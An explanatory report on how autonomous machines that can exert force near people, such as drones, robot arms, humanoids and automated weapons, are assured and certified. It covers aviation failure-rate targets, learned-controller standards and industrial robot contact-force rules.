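# Assurance and certification of autonomous systems that use force near people

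## What must be shown before a machine may use force near people

Assurance is the evidence and argument that an autonomous system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certification is a formal decision by an authority, or by a body it recognises, that the system meets set requirements. Both practices developed around aircraft, factory machinery and chemical plants. They are harder to apply when a machine pushes, flies or fires without a person directing each movement, and when bystanders may be within reach.

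*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) calls a system autonomous if it can operate independently of human control. London's Docklands Light Railway has met that definition for years and has a good safety record. Barriers keep people off its tracks, and a signalling system governs its traffic. Autonomous systems are harder to make safe when their surroundings change and sensors cover them only in part, or when nobody can write down the system's goals completely. A robot working among people usually has both problems.

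### Force as a by-product and force as the purpose

Force is a by-product of what machines such as box-moving robot arms and light-show drones do, and if one of them hits somebody, something has gone wrong. On 21 December 2024, a company launched 500 small drones, each weighing about a kilogram, beside Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a chain of set-up errors. The final flight paths were never sent to the drones. The show was misaligned by 7 degrees, which brought the electronic flight boundary too close to the audience, and the crew had set that boundary to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. Drones collided and fell, and one struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injury.

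Other machines are built to use force. The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships at close range, detects, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. The U.S. Navy describes it as the only deployed close-in weapon that performs all those steps autonomously. Similar weapons are becoming more common on land. The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that there are more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv, and Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports that such turrets have intercepted drones. Terrill (2026), in *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*, reported on an interceptor that launches at a threat as soon as the system detects one.

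For a robot arm, any hard contact with a person is a failure, and stopping usually helps. A weapon can fail by attacking people or objects its operators did not mean to attack, which is called an unintended engagement, or by holding fire when the people relying on it need it to shoot. Weapons also produce force as a by-product. For example, when a turret near a city bursts shrapnel in front of a drone, fragments and wreckage fall on whatever is below.

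### Who is at risk, and who agreed to it

An operator runs the machine, knows roughly what it will do and can often stop it. A trained worker shares a space with it, and their employer owes them duties of care. Both have accepted some risk, though a worker who needs the wage has not done so entirely freely. A bystander is a person near the system who neither operates it nor is its intended target, and who in most cases has not been asked to accept the risk. A target is the person or object the operators intend the force to reach. Human targets have not consented either, so where attacking them is lawful, the justification comes from the law of war or of self-defence.

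Bystanders are also the hardest group to plan for, because they have had no training and some are small children. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, June 2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid, which weighs about 70 pounds, landing a spin kick on a young onlooker in China's Xinjiang region. The child escaped serious injury. The incident is decent evidence of how close the public will stand to a robot, but poor evidence about autonomy, because staff may have been operating the robot at the time.

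Both the mix of people and the hazards depend on the setting. McDermid and colleagues give the example of one humanoid design used in both a factory and a retirement home. The hazards and precautions differ between the two, even though the hardware may be identical. Engineers therefore approve a machine for an operating domain, meaning stated conditions of place, weather, traffic and people.

### Hazards, failure rates and integrity levels

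A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to injury or death, such as an arm swinging at full speed with someone within reach. Severity is how bad the injury would be. Risk combines severity with probability, according to an international standard's definition in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*.

Many faults hurt nobody. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* explains that IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, treats a failure as dangerous if it could put the safety system into a dangerous state or stop it from doing its job. A robot that halts for no reason has failed safely. Designers often trade one kind of failure for the other. Ron Bell, an engineer at Britain's Health and Safety Executive who chaired an international working group on functional safety, points out that adding a second protection channel, so that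 either one can shut the plant down, makes the plant safer but also causes more needless shutdowns.

The dangerous failure rate is how often a system fails in a way that can hurt someone. Engineers count it per hour for a function that runs continuously, such as speed control, and per demand for one that runs only when needed, such as an emergency stop.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 mobile robots and each works 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 4 million hours. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet would average four a year. At one per billion hours, it would average one every 250 years. The owner of a single robot would struggle to notice the difference, because even at the higher rate that robot would average only one dangerous failure every 250 years.

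An integrity level is a grade of required rigour or reliability for a safety function. Aviation has development assurance levels (DAL), machinery has performance levels (PL) and general industry has safety integrity levels (SIL). The SIL bands look like this, with the fleet's yearly total worked out for each:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Across the 1,000-robot fleet |
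|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 4 to 40 a year |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in 2.5 years to 4 a year |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in 25 years to one in 2.5 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in 250 years to one in 25 years |

The level applies to one safety function, not the whole robot. A dangerous failure also does not always cause an injury. If somebody stands within reach for a tenth of the working hours, four failures a year would cause an injury about once every two and a half years. This estimate assumes that failures occur at the same rate whether or not people are nearby, which is doubtful for a robot whose hardest task is perceiving people.

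Developers usually seek approval for a machine with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A rate alone is not enough. McDermid and colleagues lay out part of a safety case in which the top claim is that the developers have defined the scope of safe operation completely and correctly. Narrower claims support it, for instance that their description of the operating domain includes everything there that could affect safety, and that they have identified all the relevant scenarios. Validation reports support these narrower claims. A critic can then challenge a particular step in the argument, for instance by naming a scenario that the developers missed.

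### Random faults and design errors

These calculations require a failure rate, which worn bearings and ageing circuits have. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* defines a random failure as one that nobody can predict with certainty, though its rate may be predictable. Engineers can estimate the rate by running many copies of a part and counting the breakdowns. They can also duplicate the part. If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together about once in a million.

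A design error is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever its trigger occurs. Duplication does not help, because two channels running the same faulty software fail at the same moment. Bell calls these failures, together with those from shared causes such as a common power supply, the limiting factor on safety integrity. Writing the second channel in a different programming language may not help much either, because most of the mistakes are in the specification (the exact statement of what the system must always or never do), which both channels share.

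Hardware failure figures do not cover design errors. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that manufacturers meet numerical targets for random hardware failures but handle systematic failures, meaning design errors and similar faults, through rigorous development processes. A safety integrity level (SIL) therefore includes both a numerical target and a required degree of rigor in development, and someone has to judge whether the development was rigorous enough.

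GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, documents a design error whose effects grew the longer the system ran. The Patriot air-defence system counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, then converted the count into a form it could calculate with. Its registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew with the count. The computer used the time and the speed of an incoming missile to work out where the radar should search next. After one hour, the clock was off by 0.0034 seconds and the search area by about 7 metres. After 100 hours, the clock was off by 0.3433 seconds and the search area by 687 metres.

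Israeli users of the Patriot missile system had reported that its search area shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours of running. The shift grew in proportion to running time, and at 50 percent, after about 20 hours, the system lost its target. On 25 February 1991, the Patriot battery guarding the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. It never engaged the Scud missile that hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Four days before the attack, the Patriot project office had warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

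No component had broken, and restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The designers had expected the system to be used in Europe and to run for only a few hours at a site before moving. In that role, the error might never have caused a missed target. At Dhahran, failure was close to certain once the system had been running for more than 20 hours. The apparent failure rate from a design error therefore depends on how often a given use triggers the error, and it can change completely when the operating domain changes.

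Human slips are hard to classify as either systematic or random. Bell lists wrong data entry by operators among the systematic faults, but the IADC Lexicon counts errors from inattention, stress or tiredness as random. The set-up mistakes in Orlando could be classed as either, and the choice determines whether anyone tries to quantify them.

### Learned controllers

A learned controller is control software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program feeds it examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) distinguishes the training data developers use to build the network, the test data they use to check it, and the verification data a separate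 team may hold back for assurance. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks consider systems of this kind the greatest assurance challenge in autonomy.

With conventional safety software, an assessor can take a requirement, such as that the arm must stop when a person crosses a line, and find the code that implements it and the test that exercises that code. The assessor can then check for code that no requirement explains. Nothing in a trained network corresponds to that code. The stopping behaviour, if the network has it, is spread across the weights, and no engineer set any of them to satisfy a particular requirement. McDermid and colleagues describe the objectives as "not directly defined".

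Developers can still set requirements for the network as a whole, such as how often it must detect a person at a given distance. Alexander and colleagues judge that existing standards adequately cover many of the issues with the ordinary software and chips that run the network. The remaining gap is the learned behaviour itself, where the main questions about the data are whether the examples resemble what the machine will encounter in use and what level of performance would be good enough.

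A learned controller's mistakes are design errors in the sense above. With its weights fixed, a network normally gives the same output for the same input, and every robot in a fleet of 1,000 has the same flaw. Investigators could describe the Patriot's trigger in one sentence once they had found it, but a network may have a great many triggers, such as an odd posture in poor light, and nobody has a list of them.

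### Humans in, on and out of the loop

One response is to keep a person involved. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides weapons into the usual three categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only when a person commands it. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and applies force with no human input. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision is too limited to matter.

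The labels are hard to apply in practice because they can describe a system's setting rather than the system itself. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* places the Patriot in the first group because an operator must press a "Confirm" button before it engages, but GAO describes the Patriot's control station as allowing manual or automated command. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites an account of a system that can run in any of the three ways, "depending on the preference of the operator".

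Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which decision is being considered. *Principles into Practice* uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then flies to the area, finds the target with its own radar and steers itself in. A human is in the loop for the launch but not for the final guidance. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* distinguishes between setting the rules a weapon follows and firing it, and people can control one without controlling the other.

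Civilian machines also have supervisors. After the drones collided in Orlando, the pilot, who was on the loop, watched the drones and their telemetry and concluded that letting the show continue was safer for the audience than pausing it.

### Who decides

Aviation authorities make the decision for aircraft, including drones. They set numerical targets for the most serious failures of large aircraft and can grant exceptions; the Orlando show flew under a waiver from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Industrial robots fall under machinery law, and standards bodies write most of the technical detail, including limits on how hard a robot may press or strike. Armed forces largely certify their own systems. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons for legality, and each state reviews its own.

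The groups involved disagree about what should satisfy these bodies. Aviation engineers rely on failure-rate targets and closely controlled development, while the robot industry relies on keeping contact too gentle to injure. Some computer scientists want a mathematical proof that a learned controller meets its specification. Others would leave the controller unproved and add a runtime monitor, a simpler component that overrides the controller before it crosses a limit and starts a fallback action such as stopping, climbing or holding fire. Military testers favour realistic trials, after which a commander or official accepts the remaining risk. Campaigners and many lawyers want a person in control of each use of force, and want some weapons banned regardless of test results. The groups differ over whether anyone can demonstrate a low enough failure rate, whether engineers can specify harm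 to bystanders and sensors can detect it, whether human supervisors catch a machine's errors, and whether a safe fallback action always exists.

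## Aviation's case for failure-rate targets and controlled development

Aviation regulators base safety requirements on the consequences of failure. Engineers list the ways each function of an aircraft could fail and judge how severe each failure would be. The worst failures must be very rare. Where engineers cannot calculate a failure rate, as with software, the severity of a failure determines how strict the development process must be. This sets the tolerance for failure before the aircraft flies, and the manufacturer cannot relax it after seeing the test results. It also directs the most effort to the systems whose failure could kill people, so a coffee maker need not meet the same standard as a flight-control computer.

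### Where one in a billion comes from

Early airliners had to survive any single fault. As designers added systems whose failure could destroy the aircraft, this requirement was no longer enough, and in 1970 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring manufacturers to consider combinations of faults too. FAA (1982) explained that some of the new systems were too complex to judge from conventional analysis, tests and past experience alone. The agency then assigned numbers to terms such as "improbable".

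Aviation's best-known failure-rate target, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, comes from accident statistics and an assumption. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, aircraft had historically suffered about one serious accident per million hours from operational and airframe causes, and about 10 percent of those came from system failures. For a new design to do no worse, all its systems together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. The last step, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, is to assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and divide the allowance among them. Each condition is then allowed to occur once per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

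The figure of 100 conditions is a round number rather than an actual count. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would pass every individual check but have ten times the intended accident rate.

The target still allows some accidents. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would have about a 6 percent chance of ever occurring in that fleet. If the type had 100 such conditions, they would cause about six accidents.

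### The severity table

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both apply these limits to large aeroplanes under their versions of rule 25.1309. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on its version, defines five classes of failure condition. The last column gives the matching level of software development for each class.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
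|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The numbers are averages over a typical flight, and the FAA intends them to supplement engineering judgment. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. It counts a set of failures as a single failure if engineers cannot show that they are independent, so the failures of two computers that share a power supply may count as one. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria across aircraft systems, including flight controls and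 engines.

The FAA tells manufacturers to consider ground crew where relevant, for instance when a door might move unexpectedly. Keeping the aircraft in the air provides most of the protection for people under the flight path.

The FAA also exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from the probability rule because evacuations vary too much for anyone to define suitable scenarios. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or demonstrate the equipment's reliability. This case looks much like the bystander problem, and it gives aviation a precedent for dropping a probability target when human behaviour makes it meaningless.

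### One function, from hazard to software

A thrust reverser, for example, redirects an engine's exhaust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. Engineers first carry out a functional hazard assessment, following a guide called ARP4761A. They ask what happens in each phase of flight if the function fails or operates unintentionally. A reverser that stays shut on landing lengthens the stopping distance, which may be a minor or major problem depending on the aircraft. A reverser that moves while a mechanic is beside the engine could kill the mechanic. One that opens in flight can be catastrophic. In 1991, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people aboard died.

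Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the unwanted event down to the failures that could produce it. Suppose the reverser opens in flight only if the control computer sends a false command and a separate lock also fails. If each failure has a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a given hour, and the two are independent, both happen in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, so the design passes.

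But suppose the lock can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. On average, there is then a 0.5 percent chance that the lock is already broken when the false command arrives. The combined rate becomes 5 in 100 million hours, 50 times the limit. The engineers have to require more frequent checks, add a warning or add another lock. The approach works best in cases like this, where the calculation reveals a dangerous maintenance interval before it causes a death.

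ARP4754B, a guide to developing aircraft systems, describes how to assign levels of rigour to development work. A function with a catastrophic failure condition needs development assurance level A. If two independent parts would both have to go wrong to cause that failure, the developer can build one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B.

DO-178C, the software standard, then lists what the programmers must show. Level A has 71 objectives, level B 69, level C 62 and level D 26, while level E has none. At higher levels, people independent of the developers must check more of the objectives. At level C the tests must run every statement in the code. At level B they must also take every decision both ways. At level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

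None of this produces a failure rate for the software. In the fault tree, an engineer can enter a failure rate for the lock, but only a letter for the software, showing the level to which it was developed. DO-178C states that developing software to a level does not imply a failure rate for it. A manufacturer's calculation that a catastrophic failure will occur less than once in a billion hours therefore covers only hardware, and assumes that level A software contains too few errors to matter. Testing could not confirm the figure before the system enters service, because it would take billions of hours.

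### Counting the people under a drone

When a drone has nobody aboard, the severity of a crash depends on who is underneath. JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities, built its method for assessing drone flights, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), around this. Version 2.5 aims for no more than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. The airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ is a thousand times lower, but it applies to one failure condition out of many, whereas SORA's target covers deaths from all crashes together.

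The reasoning behind the method is a multiplication:

deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × people per square metre × area the crash sweeps × chance that a person struck dies

The table shows how rare crashes must be to meet the target at the top of each SORA population band, assuming that a crashing drone sweeps 10 square metres and kills everyone it hits. It also gives the initial ground risk class that SORA assigns to a drone up to 1 metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second.

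| People per square kilometre | Crashes allowed, in this example | SORA's initial class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | One per 50 hours | 2 |
| Under 50 | One per 500 hours | 3 |
| Under 500 | One per 5,000 hours | 4 |
| Under 5,000 | One per 50,000 hours | 5 |
| Under 50,000 | One per 500,000 hours | 6 |

SORA raises a drone flight's ground risk class by one for each tenfold increase in the number of people below. Larger and faster drones start in a higher class, and an operator can lower the class, for example by fitting a parachute. If the final class is above 7, the flight falls outside SORA and needs something closer to the certification of a crewed aircraft. Otherwise, SORA combines the class with the risk of hitting other aircraft to assign one of six levels of assurance. At the lowest levels, an operator can declare that it meets many of the safety objectives, but at the highest, an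 outside body has to check.

An aircraft therefore needs less software assurance when it flies over fewer people. A controller whose reliability nobody can demonstrate may be tolerable over empty farmland, where the aircraft could crash every few days and still meet the target.

The method suits drones that pass over people better than drones that work among them. The multiplication assumes that where a drone crashes is unrelated to where people are, which is not true of a drone that follows someone or flies up to them. Average population density can also miss a crowd. An audience at one person per square metre has a density of a million people per square kilometre, however few people the census records in the neighbourhood. SORA puts gatherings in a top band of over 50,000 people per square kilometre, but an operator still has to recognise that a gathering will be there, and the drones still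 have to stay on the right side of the boundary, which they failed to do in Orlando.

### What machine learning breaks

Most of this framework assumes that somebody wrote the software to meet requirements. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns from a joint committee with its European counterpart EUROCAE, reviews whether existing standards could accommodate machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the same committee, lists the lost link between requirements and a neural network's inner workings as one of the gaps.

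Strict test coverage requirements also lose most of their value with neural networks. In ordinary code, if a test suite never reaches some branch, engineers know that a behaviour has gone unchecked. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree. One test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage, and engineers learn almost nothing from the result. They also warn that converting a network from the powerful computers used for training to the small ones on an aircraft can subtly change its behaviour.

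Regulators could omit a failure rate for ordinary software because they expected developers to find and remove its errors. But a network that recognises people has a measured error rate, and nobody expects it to be zero. Suppose it misses one person in 10,000 encounters and has one encounter an hour. If every miss is dangerous, its rate of 10⁻⁴ misses per hour is a thousand times the limit for a hazardous failure. Better training may reduce the rate by a factor of ten. The remaining hundredfold reduction has to come from other sensors, barriers or people getting out of the way.

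### The replacement standard

The joint committee is writing a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The standard's central idea is learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the data and training as well as in the code. Developers first specify what the network must do and where, then collect data, train the network and test it. They then install it on the aircraft's computer and check that its performance hasn't changed.

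de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, tried a draft of the standard on a hypothetical network that helps a tanker aircraft refuel others in flight. The network finds the receiving aircraft in a camera image. A system requirement to work under clear and cloudy skies became a requirement to work in four lighting conditions, from sunny morning to cloudy afternoon. That in turn became a requirement on the data: each condition must make up a quarter of the images, and every image must carry a label for its lighting. Separate test images check whether the network copes with scenes it has not seen, including ones where the refuelling boom hides the other aircraft.

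This restores some traceability, because an auditor can trace the sky requirement to a folder of pictures, though not to the weights. It works only for conditions that someone thought to list. This is the weak point for machines among the public, because the things a child might do near a robot can't all be listed in a table the way two aircraft types and four kinds of light can.

The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only if training ends before the network enters service. It also stops at level C, which excludes any component that needs level A or B. Under the severity table, that includes any component whose failure alone could kill someone. The rules on independent parts may offer a way around this limit, since a level C network could work alongside a level A component that can stop it, such as a runtime monitor. But according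 to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not accept a lower level merely because the network is part of a larger system.

The standard will not at first cover reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error against a score. Developers often use this method for controllers that balance, walk or manoeuvre, so the standard will fit the part of a robot that recognises a person better than the part that decides how to move around them. The EUROCAE working group's page, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives 30 June 2027 as the target date for a document that only identifies the gaps for reinforcement learning.

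The standard, ED-324, is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026, while the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### What EASA and the FAA accept so far

EASA wants general rules for AI in place before it writes specific ones. It sorts AI into levels by the role left to people: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 cooperates with a person under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 the agency published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework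 to particular branches of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal or published the second.

A drone or robot that acts by itself near people belongs in Level 3, which only a discussion document addresses. EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 3 of its Concept Paper for comment until 12 August, adding Level 3 and reinforcement learning to its earlier guidance. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and that the person needs a workable role, training and a way to override the system.

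The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its current roadmap, from 2024, distinguishes "learned" systems, whose training has ended, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The first approvals will go only to learned systems. The roadmap recommends starting with functions that can do little harm and gaining experience with uncrewed aircraft and cargo flights, which follows the same logic as SORA. In one early project, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be enough at level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the partners chose this function because its failure would have little effect, so that they could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

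It is a sensible place to begin, but far removed from a machine that touches people. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US final report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI for tasks such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, although researchers have proved some properties of collision-avoidance networks.

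### What the civil rules leave out for military aircraft

EASA's rules do not apply to military aircraft, so each European state sets its own, often by adapting civil standards. Capdevila Llompart (2023) found in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* that military work on certifying AI lagged behind the civil effort.

Learning assurance is harder to apply to military systems because it depends on describing where the machine will operate, and a military customer may keep that secret from the developer. An enemy will also try to push the machine outside that description with decoys and jammers. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest updating networks often in response, but each update may require a new round of certification, and civil procedures are not designed for updates at that pace.

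The bigger omission is the weapon's effect. In a second example, de Cacqueray and colleagues assessed a network on a surveillance drone that recognises military targets and reports them to a human operator, who makes the decisions. Following the civil method, they gave it level E, meaning no safety effect, because the method covers what a failure does to the aircraft and the people around it, and treats the operator as responsible for what happens next. Yet if the network labels a bus as a military truck and the operator believes it, the people on the bus may die. The example requirements specify that a tenth of the images in most sets must include decoys, but none mentions civilian vehicles or people.

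The paper still recommends learning assurance for such a system, for the sake of the mission. An armed force that wanted the severity table to cover harm to bystanders would have to add unintended engagement, and perhaps failure to fire, as failure conditions.

### Does controlled development measure safety?

Critics object that following a careful process does not show that software is safe, because a developer can satisfy all 71 level A objectives without measuring how often the software will hurt someone. The FAA has raised a version of this objection to ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the network that flies. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input, then show that the finished system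 meets them.

Controlled development also cannot make up for a bad judgment in the hazard assessment it starts from. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing's hazard assessment classed unintended activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. In 2018 and 2019 the function activated on false readings and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The software had worked as its requirements specified. Congress changed the certification law in 2020, and FAA guidance issued in 2024 implements that law's requirement to document failure modes and the pilot response times that manufacturers assume.

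Regulators respond by pointing to aviation's safety record. The FAA introduced its failure-rate targets so that the growing number of safety-critical systems would not make catastrophic accidents more likely, and airliners have since become far more computerised and far safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated that airline passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. If evidence of a controlled development process were worthless, software should by now have caused many more accidents than it has.

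That safety record is a strong argument for keeping the system in aviation, but a weaker one for using it elsewhere. The record also depends on trained pilots, regular maintenance, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from DO-178C. Nearly all of the record comes from software that people wrote, rather than software learned from data. A company putting its first learned controller on a pavement can copy the severity table and document templates in a few months, but it will not have the pilots or the decades of investigated accidents.

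## The robot industry's case for limiting contact force

Aviation tries to make dangerous failures rare. Robot makers can instead build a machine that cannot hit hard enough to injure anyone. A wrong movement then causes a bruise at worst, so nobody has to prove that the software is correct.

The case for limiting contact force is attractive for learned controllers because it does not depend on how they work. A neural network may send the arm in any direction at any moment, as long as a much simpler system caps the speed and force. Engineers can check the cap with a force gauge. The approach also allows for unpredictable bystanders, because engineers assume that the robot will hit somebody. However, the cap makes the robot slower and weaker, and people still have to trust the cap and the injury data used to set it.

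### How the 2025 standard works

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025 to replace the 2011 editions. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, up from just a few. Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group, expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

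The integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working installation, starts with a risk assessment. It lists the tasks, the people nearby and the ways the robot could touch them, including through foreseeable misuse. For each hazard, it asks how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. It removes the hazard by design if possible, and otherwise adds guards or safety functions.

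Each safety function needs a performance level (PL). According to IBF Solutions, Part 2 sets a default of PL d for the protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects someone, and for the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed. The emergency stop needs only PL c. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* defines PL d as at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same band as SIL 2. The 1,000-robot fleet in the earlier example could therefore have up to four dangerous failures a year for each such function. PL d is somewhat looser than aviation's limit for a hazardous failure, which is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

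The software that plans the arm's movements has no performance level, and the industry argues that it does not need one as long as the safety functions can always override it.

Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, set out the three conditions for Class I:

- The moving parts weigh 10 kg or less.
- The top speed is 250 millimetres per second or less.
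- The maximum force is 50 newtons or less, about the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes.

The robot must meet these conditions through its physical capability alone, without safety software. Its safety functions then need only PL b, which would allow 12 to 40 dangerous failures a year across the same fleet. All other robots are Class II and generally need PL d. Their makers normally must build two channels, but the new edition also allows a single channel with automatic tests if its dangerous failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

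A Class I robot can still be used in a dangerous application. Ferraro and colleagues point out that if an integrator links a PL c stop on the gripper in series with a PL b stop on the robot, the combination may reach only PL b. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Nelson Shea's example of a "wimpy" robot handling a knife, which still needs a guard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative.

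Most of the rules for such applications come from ISO/TS 15066, a separate 2016 specification that the new edition absorbed. Its two main ways to let people and moving robots share a space are to keep them a calculated distance apart or to let them touch within force limits. The contents list of the British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), labels the annex on separation distance "normative", meaning binding, but the annex on contact limits only "informative".

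### Keeping a safe distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The required gap is the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed used in machinery standards. The last three values in the table are illustrative.

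| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 m |
| Sr | The robot's movement before it begins to brake | 0.10 m |
| Ss | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor registers it | 0.20 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Zr | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m |
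| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.20 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking. A robot would need to stay about 2.2 metres from a child running at 4 metres per second. In a shopping centre, where people pass within a metre all day, a robot that kept to either distance would spend much of its time standing still.

The calculation also assumes that the sensors detect the person in time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the reaction times must be worst-case values that account for hardware faults before a performance level can be claimed for the function. If the sensing relies on a neural network, the argument again depends on trusting a learned component, because the distance does not protect someone the network fails to detect.

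### Letting the robot make contact

Under power and force limiting, the engineer uses the largest force a body part may receive to calculate how fast the robot may hit it. The robot does not need to detect anyone in advance. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) gives the full derivation.

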